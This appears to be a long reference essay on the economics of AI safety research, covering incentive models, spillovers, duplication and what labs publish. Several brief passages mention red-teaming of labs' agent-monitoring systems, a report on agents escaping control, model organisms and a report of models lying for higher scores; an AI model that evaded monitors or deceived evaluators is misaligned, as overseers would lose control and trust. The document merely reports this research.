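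The lab moves first and decides how much safety data to collect. It then bargains with each firm over the fee for using the system. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is

$$c = a + \frac{b}{(k + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

where $a$ is the cost that would remain after perfect safety training, $b$ is the size of the accident cost that more data can reduce, $k$ is the firm's own data and $n$ is the lab's, counting one unit for the safety the system starts with. The learning exponent $\beta$ determines how quickly accidents fall. With $\beta$ at 0.5, a firm has to quadruple its data to halve this part of its costs. The exponent $\rho$ is below 1 because the lab's data is less relevant to any particular business. With $\rho$ at 0.5, 100 units from the lab are worth only 10 of a firm's own, but they help every firm at once,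 while a firm's own data helps nobody else.

The firms compete by choosing how much to sell (Cournot competition), and prices adjust until customers buy that amount. A firm's price falls when it or its rivals sell more. Rivals' sales matter more when the products are more similar, as measured by $\gamma$, which ranges from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for interchangeable ones.

A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it sells more. This lowers its rivals' prices and sales. Customers in the model never compare products for safety, though the reputational part of the accident cost may represent a similar effect.

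Each firm weighs lower accident costs against the price of data, here $\lambda$ per unit. It adds data until the total, including the useful part of the lab's, reaches

$$k_m = \left(\frac{\beta b A}{\lambda}\right)^{1/(1+\beta)}$$

unless the lab has already supplied more than that. $A$ is the private incentive, the profit a firm gains for each unit by which its cost per sale falls:

$$A = \frac{2(2+\gamma(m-2))}{(2-\gamma)(2+\gamma(m-1))}\,Mq^*$$

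where $m$ is the number of user firms, $M$ is the size of the market and $q^*$ is what each firm would sell per customer if the AI system were perfectly trained. Tsoy then asks what firms would do if they maximised the whole industry's profit, including the lab's, or market welfare, which adds what customers gain. The formula for $k_m$ stays the same, but one of these takes the place of $A$:

$$A^{\text{ind}} = \frac{2}{2+\gamma(m-1)}\,Mq^* \qquad A^{\text{mw}} = \frac{3+\gamma(m-1)}{2+\gamma(m-1)}\,Mq^*$$

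The private incentive is always higher than the industry's, because a firm counts the sales it takes from rivals as a gain. It is higher than the welfare incentive only if

$$\gamma^2(m-1)+\gamma > 2$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.5, the formulas give these values, in units of $Mq^*$ and rounded:

| For each unit by which one firm's cost per sale falls | 3 firms | 10 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to that firm (private incentive) | 1.11 | 1.23 |
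| Loss to its rivals | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Gain to the industry | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Gain to customers | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Gain in market welfare | 1.33 | 1.15 |

With ten firms, three quarters of what a firm gains from research is profit taken from its rivals. Customers gain from lower prices, but not quite as much as the rivals lose, so the firm does slightly too much research. With three firms, customers gain more than the rivals lose, so the firm does too little research by the welfare standard, though still more than would maximize the industry's profit.

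At this degree of similarity, firms do too much safety research by the welfare standard only if there are at least eight of them. The threshold falls to three firms if the products are nearly identical, with $\gamma$ at 0.9, and rises to 47 if $\gamma$ is only 0.2. Two firms never do too much safety research.

These errors are small. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the ten firms each have about 4 percent more safety data than is best for welfare, and the three firms each have about 11 percent less. If the lab supplies part of the data, the percentage error in the firms' own spending is larger. For a firm that collects nearly all its own data, the 4 percent excess wastes only about 0.1 percent of the ideal budget. But the ten firms have two and a half times as much data as would maximize industry profit, so they would have good reason to agree to spend less.

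A firm can do too much safety research by the welfare standard and still do less than a firm with fewer competitors. Each of the ten firms does too much, but it ends up with about 36 percent less safety data than each of the three, which do too little. It sells less than they do, so it has less to gain from preventing accidents.

### Why the lab may still do too little

The lab in Tsoy's model earns nothing directly from making its system safer, but user firms will pay more for a system that causes fewer accidents. The lab pays for its research before it bargains with them over the fee. If they have equal bargaining power and the fee is a fixed subscription, the lab gets half of what a firm gains from using the system. If the lab charges for each use, the fee raises the cost of each sale, so firms sell less. With ten firms and $\gamma$ at 0.5, the lab's share is then about 41 percent.

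Suppose $\rho$ is 0.5, data costs the lab and the ten firms the same, and the firms pay subscriptions. The industry spends least when the lab has 25 units of safety data, which are worth 5 units to each firm. Because the lab receives only half the benefit, it stops at 6.25 units, worth 2.5 to each firm. If each firm wants more than 5 units in total, it makes up the missing 2.5 on its own. The lab saves 18.75 and the firms spend an extra 25, so the industry spends 6.25 more for the same level of safety.

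In this case the lab's shortfall does not make the products less safe, but it does if the firms rely only on the lab's data. With ten firms, half of the private incentive of 1.23 is about 0.62, so the lab does more than would maximise industry profit but much less than would maximise welfare.

The firms would gain by jointly paying the lab to do more, but each bargains separately. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem and suggests that a subsidy to the lab might help.

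### How far the result applies to AI labs

The companies that may invest too much in safety in this model are the lab's customers, and the lab itself has no competitors. Tsoy also considers several labs and expects safety investment to stay the same, because a customer that can threaten to switch labs negotiates a lower fee but has the same reasons to prevent accidents. In that version, however, labs and customers pair up before anyone invests in safety, so a lab cannot win customers by having a safer system. The return on a lab's data also grows with the number of customers it serves, so a lab with only a few would presumably collect less data.

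One could instead treat the labs as the competing firms. Four labs would do too much research by the welfare standard if $\gamma$ were above two thirds, and three labs would if it were above about 0.78. Nobody seems to have estimated $\gamma$ for AI models. Customers can switch between models easily, which suggests that it may be high, but many businesses pay for both Claude and ChatGPT, so they seem to see some difference between them.

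The bigger problem is that Tsoy's main measure of welfare includes the accident costs that firms bear but leaves out uncompensated direct harm to customers. An appendix adds this harm, and a small amount is enough to reverse the result for ten firms. They do too little safety research if the harm that more data would reduce exceeds about 8 percent of the firm's own accident costs that data can reduce. If the harm is as large as those costs, firms do too little regardless of how many there are or how similar their products are. Harm to outsiders would count in the same way if it grew with sales.

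Tsoy mentions an effect in the opposite direction. Some harm may remain however much safety data a firm collects. Firms with lower accident costs sell more, which increases this remaining harm, so the best amount of safety investment may be lower than it first appears. If most harm is of this kind, counting it strengthens the case that firms invest too much in safety.

Labs also bear some accident costs themselves, which the main model leaves out. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that Anthropic told investors it might have to withdraw, retrain or modify a model at significant expense if dangerous abilities were discovered after release. Tsoy finds that such new costs lead to more safety investment if data can reduce them. If data can't reduce them, they mainly lower profits and leave everyone with less reason to invest. Moving existing liability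 from the user firms to the lab changes only the fee.

Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers only smaller errors that become rarer with more data, such as toxic answers or unqualified advice. Leaving out shared hazards and assuming that a firm's safety work never helps a rival both favour the conclusion that firms do too much safety research. Collecting training data is also a narrow form of safety research, and the model barely applies to interpretability or other exploratory work.

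By contrast, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites economic theory and studies of other industries in which competitive firms tend to spend too little on safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. The report judges that AI fits this description. It adds that fear for their reputation may give labs stronger incentives to invest in safety than short-term competition suggests, but it reports no known direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

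### Paying for the same work several times

Labs can also spend too much by repeating each other's work. Suppose four labs each pay 10 to make the same finding, which is worth 12 to each of them, and keep it secret. Each lab makes a profit of 2, but together they pay 40 for something that one lab could have discovered for 10 and shared. Their systems are no safer than if they had shared the finding, and might even be less safe than society would want, since a lab that has to discover everything for itself has less money for other projects.

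Separate groups build similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that check both users' requests and the model's answers. The company trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to allow and block. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents another filter organised around a constitution, though it checks only the user's request. According to *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), companies have also written their own lists of risks for such filters to detect, and each list partly overlaps with an academic list of 21 risks from 2022.

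None of this proves that work was wasted, because the filters serve different purposes. HaloGuard's developers made a filter for several languages and released it for others to download, while Anthropic built its filters to guard its own models. Even when a method is public, each lab still has to adapt it to its own products. Duplication would be wasteful if two labs each paid to discover something that either could have learned from the other. Because the work is secret, outsiders can rarely tell when this happens.

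Some repetition is worthwhile because it catches mistakes. Suppose a model can help with a dangerous attack, and a test has a 20 percent chance of missing this. A second independent test by another team lowers the chance that every test misses it to 4 percent, and a third lowers it to 0.8 percent. If missing the danger would cause harm of 100 and each test costs 10 in the same units, the second test is worth running because it prevents expected harm of 16, but the third is not because it prevents only 3.2.

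A second team's test is worth less if both teams make the same mistakes, as they may if they use the same benchmark. The teams also have to compare their results, because if two labs run the same experiment in secret and get different answers, neither finds out that one of them must be wrong.

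## The view that the mix of safety research is wrong, whatever the total

Trout expects competition to produce plenty of research on chatbots that invent facts and little on rare catastrophes. If he is right, a lab could spend as much on safety research as society would want and still spend it on the wrong things.

The usual version of this view is that markets pay for safety that customers notice, such as a model that follows instructions and doesn't insult anyone. They neglect research that will matter only years from now, or that mostly protects people who don't use the product, such as victims of scams written with a model's help.

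Suppose a lab is considering two projects that cost 10 each. A politeness project would make its chatbot less likely to give embarrassing answers. It would earn the lab 12, of which 8 is profit taken from rivals. Rivals would learn something worth 1 and customers would gain 2 more than they pay, so society would gain 12 − 8 + 1 + 2 = 7, which is less than the cost. A fraud project would make it harder for criminals to use the model. It would earn the lab only 4, but rivals would learn something worth 3 and outsiders would avoid harm worth 20, so society would gain 4 + 3 + 20 = 27.

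The lab does the politeness project and drops the fraud project, so it does too much of one kind of safety research and too little of another. If it switched, society would be 20 better off with no change in the lab's budget. A subsidy for half the cost of whatever safety research the lab chose wouldn't help, because the fraud project would still cost the lab 5 and earn it 4.

### Safety work that pays for itself

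Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Some people who build AI products divide it into "alignment taxes" and "alignment windfalls". Both are investments that a company expects will help align very powerful future systems. A tax loses the company money over the next 3 to 12 months, while a windfall makes money in that time.

The standard example of a windfall is training a model on human ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that it also makes models much more helpful. Interpretability tools may be another windfall, since a company that understands its model better can find faults faster.

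In *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025), AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, argues more broadly that alignment research is probably essential for staying competitive. Nearly all the leading labs train on human or AI ratings, whether or not they care about alignment, because they could not compete otherwise. The company compares alignment to solar power, whose price fell from \$100 per watt in the 1970s to less than \$0.30, and expects investment to make other alignment methods cheaper too.

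AE Studio was seeking government and industry support for research like its own, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Four of the ten papers it lists as evidence are about making models better at mathematics, reasoning or planning, which many people would call capability research. The comparison with solar power also weakens the case for relying on the market, because solar needed decades of research and policy support before it became cheap. AE Studio concedes that not every alignment technique pays for itself, and that the ones it lists are very unlikely to be enough for systems far more capable than people.

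People who promote windfalls also give examples of taxes, such as making models withstand hostile or unfamiliar inputs, restricting what an AI agent may try out in the real world, and preventing it from acquiring money or influence. According to Delaney and colleagues, a model that handles unusual inputs more cautiously may do worse on ordinary ones, and an agent that pursues its goals less persistently may be less useful for running a supply chain. But the same work can be a tax for one product and a windfall for another. Caution may annoy someone who wants help with a poem, while a hospital may refuse to buy a model without it.

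Some safety research also benefits labs commercially, but that doesn't show that the market gets the mix right. Labs have reason to do that research anyway, so the work left undone will tend to be research that puts them at a disadvantage. The exception is research whose benefits labs haven't discovered yet or don't believe in.

### How competition steers research

In Acemoglu (2023), in *Distorted Innovation*, scientists choose between two technologies that do similar jobs, such as clean and dirty energy, and go where the profits are. Let $n$ be the amount of technology 2 divided by the amount of technology 1. Acemoglu compares the best ratio for society, $n^{SP}$, with the ratio that the market produces, $n^{EQ}$:

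$$\frac{n^{SP}}{n^{EQ}} = \left[\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_2}\cdot\frac{1+\mu_2}{1+\mu_1}\cdot\frac{1-\tau_2}{1-\tau_1}\right]^{\sigma/(1-\delta\sigma)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the markup, the amount by which price exceeds cost, as a fraction of cost. $\tau$ is the harm a technology does to outsiders relative to what it adds to output, and is negative if outsiders benefit. The exponent is larger when the two technologies are easier to substitute for each other ($\sigma$) and when past progress in a technology makes further progress in it easier ($\delta$).

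Acemoglu did not apply the formula to AI safety, but it can serve as an illustration. In this example, technology 2 is safety that customers notice, and technology 1 is safety that also protects outsiders. The markups are equal, and outsiders gain half as much from technology 1 as it adds to output, so $\tau_1$ is −0.5 and $\tau_2$ is 0. With $\sigma$ at 1 and $\delta$ at 0, the best ratio of technology 2 to technology 1 is 1/1.5, or two thirds, of the market's ratio. If the market's ratio is 3 to 1, the best ratio is 2 to 1. With $\delta$ at 0.5, the exponent doubles and the best ratio falls to about 1.3 to 1. The distortion is larger because scientists find it easiest to continue where others have already made progress.

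Markups can also skew the mix of research. Acemoglu argues that medical research focuses too much on curing disease rather than preventing it, partly because companies earn higher markups on cures. Labs may face similar incentives, since they can charge a bank more for a dependable model but can't charge the public for preventing accidents.

He discusses two other distortions he considers too hard to measure. Researchers may follow fashions, and markets may neglect alternatives that would become valuable only if conditions changed. If every lab works on improving training from human ratings and that method fails on more capable systems, there may be few other methods to use.

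*On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) shows that researchers can crowd into the wrong topics even when they receive the full social value of what they discover. Suppose two researchers can each work on one of two problems. Solving the popular problem is worth 100, solving the neglected one is worth 70, and each researcher has a 40 percent chance of solving the problem they choose. If both choose the popular problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64 percent, so their combined expected value is 64 and each can expect half of that, or 32. A researcher who switched to the neglected problem could expect only 28, so both stay, even though splitting up would raise the combined expected value to 40 + 28 = 68.

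As in Loury's patent race, neither researcher takes into account the loss they impose on the other. Patents can't correct this because they reward people for solutions, and nobody owns an unsolved problem. In one simple version of the model with many problems, the best allocation is worth up to about 20 percent more than the competitive one. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that the loss can be much larger when researchers move on to new problems after each discovery.

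The popular topics need not be the most important, because easy problems attract crowds too. Bryan and Lemus (2017), in *The direction of innovation*, similarly find that firms race for easy projects of lower value and take on difficult ones where they can keep more of the benefit. Both results seem relevant to AI safety, where experienced researchers are scarce and someone who joins a crowded topic has to leave another. Hopenhayn and Squintani's argument also applies to universities if the reward is credit for being first.

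### What labs and universities publish

Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 39 percent under improving human feedback, 24 percent under interpretability, 13 percent under robustness to unusual or hostile inputs, and 11 percent under safety evaluations. They then considered whether reputation, regulation or the usefulness of its products would give a company a reason to work on each topic.

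"Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies" identifies three topics that have few or no papers and that companies have little incentive to study. One is designing AI systems that are safe from the start, which accounted for 3 percent of the papers reviewed and is unlikely to improve products soon. Another is harm from interactions between several AI systems, which had no papers. It may be hard to tell which company is to blame for such harm, so no company has much reason to prevent it.

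The remaining topic, with a single paper, is "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to behave badly so they can study the behaviour. A lab's private return on this research could be negative even before costs. The research may alarm the public, and if it shows that the lab knew about a danger, a court may be more likely to find the lab negligent.

Interpretability fits the theory less well. Most customers don't notice it, yet it accounted for nearly a quarter of the papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest that it helps labs recruit researchers, or that it reflects the history and values of Anthropic, which wrote most of these papers. Labs also have good reason to work on evaluations, but they may prefer tests that their models can easily pass. A topic can therefore receive plenty of research that isn't much use to the public.

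A larger study, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), looked beyond the period before release. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, dated January 2020 to March 2025, from six American universities and five companies (the same three labs plus Meta and Microsoft). The researchers selected papers with words such as "safety", "bias" or "testing" in the title or abstract, then used a language model to narrow these down to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model assigned each paper to one of eight categories, such as alignment, privacy and security, or ethics and bias. If half of a paper's authors worked at a company, the company got credit for half a paper.

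Companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the influential work on ethics and bias. To find research on risks in actual use, Strauss and colleagues searched all the generative AI papers for keywords. They found such risks in only 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers. Dividing their counts by each group's total gives the following rates:

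| Topic | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
| Medical uses | 6 | 15 |
| Financial uses | 6 | 10 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

The companies published about twice as often as universities on accuracy, which customers notice, and a third as often on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. The theory predicts this pattern, but the numbers are small, with only about eight company papers on misinformation. Hospitals and banks are customers too, yet the companies published relatively little on medicine and finance. No paper from either group dealt with addiction to AI or relationships with it. *Brainrot* (2026) likewise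 argues that safety researchers overlook addiction and the loss of human skills.

The 4 percent figure depends heavily on the keywords used. The medical search, for example, used the terms "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only doctors and patients. The figures also don't show what the right share would be, since that depends on how much harm an additional paper would prevent.

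Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps partly on commercial incentives and partly on a philosophy that puts unlikely future catastrophes ahead of present harms. Delaney and colleagues worry instead that speculative research on large-scale risks is neglected. Both complaints could be correct if labs favour work that improves the next model and neglect both distant dangers and the harm existing products do to outsiders. But people who agree that the mix is wrong may still disagree about which research to fund.

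### Why counting papers can mislead

Paper counts are a rough measure of research, because a paper may take one person a few weeks or a large team a year, and labs don't publish everything. Delaney and colleagues think labs are especially likely to keep robustness research secret because it could help attackers. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although labs do build filters for their products. Labs may therefore be working on topics that look neglected in the published literature.

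In *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Finke had a language model classify 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers by title. Safety's share of Anthropic's posts appeared to fall steadily, but a reader pointed out that the count left out a separate Anthropic website with many safety posts. Some of those posts covered model organisms, one of the topics that Delaney and colleagues had expected companies to neglect. Another reader objected that labs rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of publications is weak evidence of its share of the work.

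A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026), covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. A language model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers, and their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. Interpretability made up 28 percent of the safety papers and alignment training 20 percent. Only 45 papers were about interactions between AI systems, 9 about controlling models that might be working against their developers, and 5 about model organisms.

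Such totals depend on what counts as safety. This count puts safety's share at 6.1 percent of papers in 2025, while *Brainrot* puts it at about 12 percent for a similar but wider set of conferences. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) found 6.4 percent at ten conferences that year. It also found that 11 percent of safety papers from 2020 to 2025 mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Silva and Oduro's definitions explain part of this gap, because they classified research on discrimination and privacy as ethics and allowed each paper only one label.

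Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to at most about a tenth of the safety papers in the newer count. Most authors therefore had no AI model to sell, and they too published very little on control and model organisms. Some of that work appears in reports and blog posts instead, but commercial pressure on labs is probably not the only reason these topics get so little attention at conferences.

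## How much of a lab's safety research reaches its rivals

People who think labs do too little safety research often assume that rivals can learn from it without paying for it. In Tsoy's model, where firms may do too much, rivals learn nothing from each other's research. In practice, rivals probably learn some of it, and how much varies with the kind of research. In the simplest models, surprisingly little leakage is enough to change the result from too much research to too little.

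### Leakage between two firms

The standard model comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* (1988). Two firms sell the same product. Each decides how much research to do and then how much to sell. Firm $i$'s cost per sale is

$$c_i = A - x_i - \ell x_j$$

where $A$ is the cost without any research, $x_i$ is the firm's own research, $x_j$ is its rival's and $\ell$ is the leakage rate. The model concerns production costs in general. For an AI lab, the cost per sale could include refunds, fines and repairs after a model misbehaves, and safety research would lower it.

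If leakage $\ell$ is 0.5, research that saves a firm 1 per sale also saves its rival 0.5. The rival then sells more, which lowers the price both firms receive, so leakage makes research less attractive to the firm that pays for it. But the research also lowers costs at two firms instead of one, so it is worth more to the industry. Michael Spence drew attention to both effects in *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984).

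Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, $A$ is 60, and $x$ units of research cost a firm $2x^2$, so that doing twice as much costs four times as much. The model then gives these amounts of research per firm:

| Leakage rate | What each firm chooses | Resulting fall in each firm's cost per sale | Best for the firms' joint profit | Best for buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
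| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 5.7 | 3.8 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 16.0 |

With full leakage, each firm does half as much research as it would with none, and spends a quarter as much (12.5 instead of 50). The cost per sale falls by 5 in both cases, because with leakage each firm also gets the other's results. Leakage still does harm, because research that helps both firms is worth doing on a much larger scale, and the firms do less than a sixth of the research that would be best.

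Amir, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Spillovers, subsidies, and second‐best socially optimal R&D*, find the same pattern in the standard model. When no research leaks, the firms do exactly as much as a planner who could control research but not sales would choose. They do too little once some research leaks, and the shortfall grows with the amount that leaks.

The last column of the table uses the standard of that planner, who takes as given that two competing firms sell less than would be ideal. D'Aspremont and Jacquemin also compared the firms with a planner who could set sales as well as research. By that stricter standard, the firms do too little research at every leakage rate. In the example, the ideal amount of research without leakage is 5.7, but each firm chooses 5.0.

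They also found that if the firms agree on how much research to do but still compete for customers, they do less research than they would separately when the leakage rate is below 0.5, and more when it is above 0.5. Below 0.5, they do less because much of the research only takes sales from the other firm.

### Leakage among three or more labs

This extension to more than two firms is this reference's own arithmetic. Suppose $n$ identical labs sell the same product, each sells $q$ units, and the price falls by 1 for each additional unit they sell in total. Each lab's cost per unit falls with its own research and with a share $\ell$ of each rival's research.

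Now one lab does enough additional research to lower its own cost per sale by 1, which lowers each rival's by $\ell$. When firms compete by choosing how much to sell, a firm's sales rise by $n/(n+1)$ if its own cost falls by 1, and drop by $1/(n+1)$ if one rival's cost falls by 1. A lab's profit before research costs is $q^2$, so a small increase in sales adds $2q$ per unit. The lab's gain from its additional research is therefore

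$$\frac{2q\,[n-(n-1)\ell]}{n+1}$$

The labs' total sales rise by $[1+(n-1)\ell]/(n+1)$, and the price falls by the same amount. Customers save that much on each of the $nq$ units they buy, while the labs together gain $2q$ per unit of additional sales. The gain to buyers and sellers is

$$\frac{(n+2)\,q\,[1+(n-1)\ell]}{n+1}$$

Labs do too much research if a lab's own gain is larger than the gain to buyers and sellers. That happens only if

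$$\ell < \frac{n-2}{(n-1)(n+4)}$$

This threshold is zero for two labs, which agrees with Amir and colleagues' result. It rises to 1/14 (about 7 percent) for three labs, peaks at 1/12 (about 8.3 percent) for four or five, and falls to about 6 percent for ten.

The threshold is low because leakage reduces a lab's own gain and raises everyone else's at the same time. These are the gains with five labs, in units of $q$:

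| Leakage rate | Gain to the lab that does the research | Gain to all five labs | Gain to buyers and sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.67 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| 1/12 | 1.56 | 0.44 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 5.83 |

The labs do more safety research than would maximize their joint profit whenever the leakage rate is below one half, however many labs there are. With five labs, for example, if the rate is between 1/12 and 1/2, they would like to agree on smaller safety budgets although their customers would be better off with larger ones. If executives complained that competition forced them to overspend on safety, they might be right about their profits, but it wouldn't follow that society was getting too much safety research.

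The closest published parallel is Suzumura (1992). *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in an Oligopoly with Spillovers* found that competing firms may do more research than is socially best when none of it leaks to rivals, but too little when enough of it does.

The threshold depends on several assumptions, and it disappears if labs compete by setting prices. In *Cooperative and Non-Cooperative R&D in Oligopoly*, Suzumura and Yanagawa (1991) found that firms that sell somewhat different products and compete on price do too little research, regardless of how many firms there are or how much of the research leaks. It isn't obvious whether AI labs compete this way. They advertise prices, but they also have to secure chips in advance, and a lab that has run out of computing power can't serve more customers by charging less.

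The threshold also falls if the labs' products differ. On Tsoy's scale of similarity, where 1 means interchangeable, five labs whose products score 0.75 would do too much safety research only if less than about 3 percent of it leaked to rivals.

Duplication has the opposite effect. The formula assumes that labs make different discoveries, so whatever leaks to a rival is new to it. If the rival would soon have made the same discovery, leakage is worth less than the formula implies, so labs could do too much research even at somewhat higher leakage rates.

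### Adding harm to outsiders

The threshold of 1/12 leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose that whenever research saves a lab 1 per sale, it also spares outsiders harm worth $e$ per sale. Leaving aside any harm from the additional sales, society's gain rises by $eq[1+(n-1)\ell]$, and the threshold becomes

$$\ell < \frac{n-2-e(n+1)}{(n-1)\,[n+4+e(n+1)]}$$

With five labs, the threshold falls from 1/12 to 1/16 if $e$ is 0.1, and to 1/28 if $e$ is 0.25. It reaches zero when $e$ is 0.5, so the labs never do too much research, even if they keep everything secret. With three labs, it reaches zero when $e$ is 0.25. If outsiders gain at least as much as the lab saves, the labs never do too much research, however many there are.

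The argument that labs do too much safety research therefore holds only if the research stays almost entirely secret and the failures it prevents would do little harm to outsiders. Both conditions may hold for some safety research, such as work that stops a chatbot from giving customers wrong refund amounts, but they are unlikely to hold for research on preventing large-scale cyberattacks.

### From delays to leakage rates

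A leakage rate of 1/12 is easier to judge when expressed as a delay. Suppose a safety finding is useful for two years before something better replaces it. If rivals get nothing for 22 months and then the full benefit for the last two, the leakage rate is 2/24, or 1/12. If they copy the finding after 18 months but get only half the benefit, the rate is 0.25 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. That is above 1/12 (about 8.3 percent), so labs would not do too much research.

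A lab therefore has to keep a finding secret for most of its useful life. This is difficult if customers can see the finding. It is also difficult if many employees know about it because, as Arrow pointed out, employees take what they know to their next job. It is easier to keep secret the details of training data or a filter that runs on the lab's own computers.

### What labs have shared

The clearest example of safety research reaching rivals is training on human ratings. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, and nearly all leading labs now use the method or a variant of it. Rivals got most of the benefit, but it took years. HaloGuard may be a newer example. It resembles Anthropic's filter, but we can't tell from the resemblance how much its developers relied on Anthropic's work.

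Safety policies spread faster. In September 2023, METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI, described the basic parts of a responsible scaling policy, which sets out what a company will do about severe risks as its models become more capable. By February 2025, it could list published policies from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. But many of these companies had promised governments in 2024 that they would publish one, so they weren't simply copying a good idea. A policy is also much easier to copy than the research a company needs to carry it out.

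Labs have also let outsiders, and sometimes one another, test their models. In the summer of 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control, and all four companies took part. Apart from exceptions that the report points out, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

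Joint testing spreads knowledge of weaknesses. A lab that reads about a rival's weakness can check its own models for the same one without having to discover the problem itself, though it still has to find a remedy. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later, with a researcher from another organisation, three weeks attacking OpenAI's. They found new vulnerabilities both times. Anyone who had worked on both projects would have a good idea of which mistakes are common, even if they kept each lab's secrets.

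Shared suppliers may spread knowledge in a similar way. Gray Swan, a company that tests and protects AI systems, counts Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its platform. If it finds a new attack while testing one lab's model, it can presumably try that attack on the other labs' models. The labs then share the cost of knowledge they all use, and the supplier has a reason to produce it because it can charge several labs. How much the labs learn from one another this way is not public.

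These examples suggest that leakage from published methods and tests is well above 1/12. The models therefore predict that labs do too little of this kind of research.

### What labs have kept back

Siegmann (2023) observed in *Economics and AI Risk* that by June 2023 most labs trying to build general AI already appeared to have stopped sharing what they learned about making models more capable. She treated the best rules for sharing safety findings as an open question.

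The two kinds of information can be hard to separate. In 2026 Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR analysed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The public needs to know this to judge how quickly the risks are growing.

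Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) before publication. According to the assessment, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

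Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said evidence was redacted from METR's work because it was commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to develop AI faster, which would make the risks worse. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

Economists would judge the two reasons differently. Secrecy protects Anthropic's profits at everyone else's expense if the information would only help rivals make better products, but it may be good for society if the information would help them build dangerous systems sooner. One redaction can serve both purposes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy is bad for society.

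The redacted evidence was about capabilities progress, not safety methods, so it doesn't measure how much safety research leaks. It does show that a lab may withhold facts about risk because a rival could benefit from them. Reviewers also saw more than the public did for an earlier risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that Anthropic gave METR a private supplement with an internal review and some results from monitoring for signs of faster research. METR also saw five passages missing from the public version.

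Rivals probably learn less from the safety work that labs usually keep private, such as the details of their filters. The leakage rate for this work may be low enough that labs do more of it than is best for buyers and sellers, at least if labs compete in the way the model assumes. Nobody seems to have measured the rate.

### Why labs publish at all

A lab that cared only about staying ahead of its rivals would publish very little unless the law required it. Labs publish a good deal, so they must expect to gain something from it.

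Publishing probably helps a lab recruit. Researchers who publish can build a reputation outside their company, so a lab that forbids publication may have to pay them more or lose them to a competitor. Delaney and colleagues partly explained the labs' many interpretability papers this way.

Publishing can also help a lab's reputation. Customers and regulators can't see how carefully a lab works, but other researchers can check a published method and say whether it is any good. A lab that has made real progress therefore has more reason to publish than one that has only made promises. It also has reason to choose results that make it look good, which is one reason published work may give too favourable a picture.

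Labs may also want to influence standards. If other companies and regulators adopt a lab's test, the lab doesn't have to change its methods to suit someone else's test, and its models have probably had more practice on the test than any rival's. But labs sometimes support tests on which their models do badly. Nvidia helped Gray Swan develop 12 of the 17 tests in a public tracker of AI risks, and one of Nvidia's models did worst on the tracker's test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

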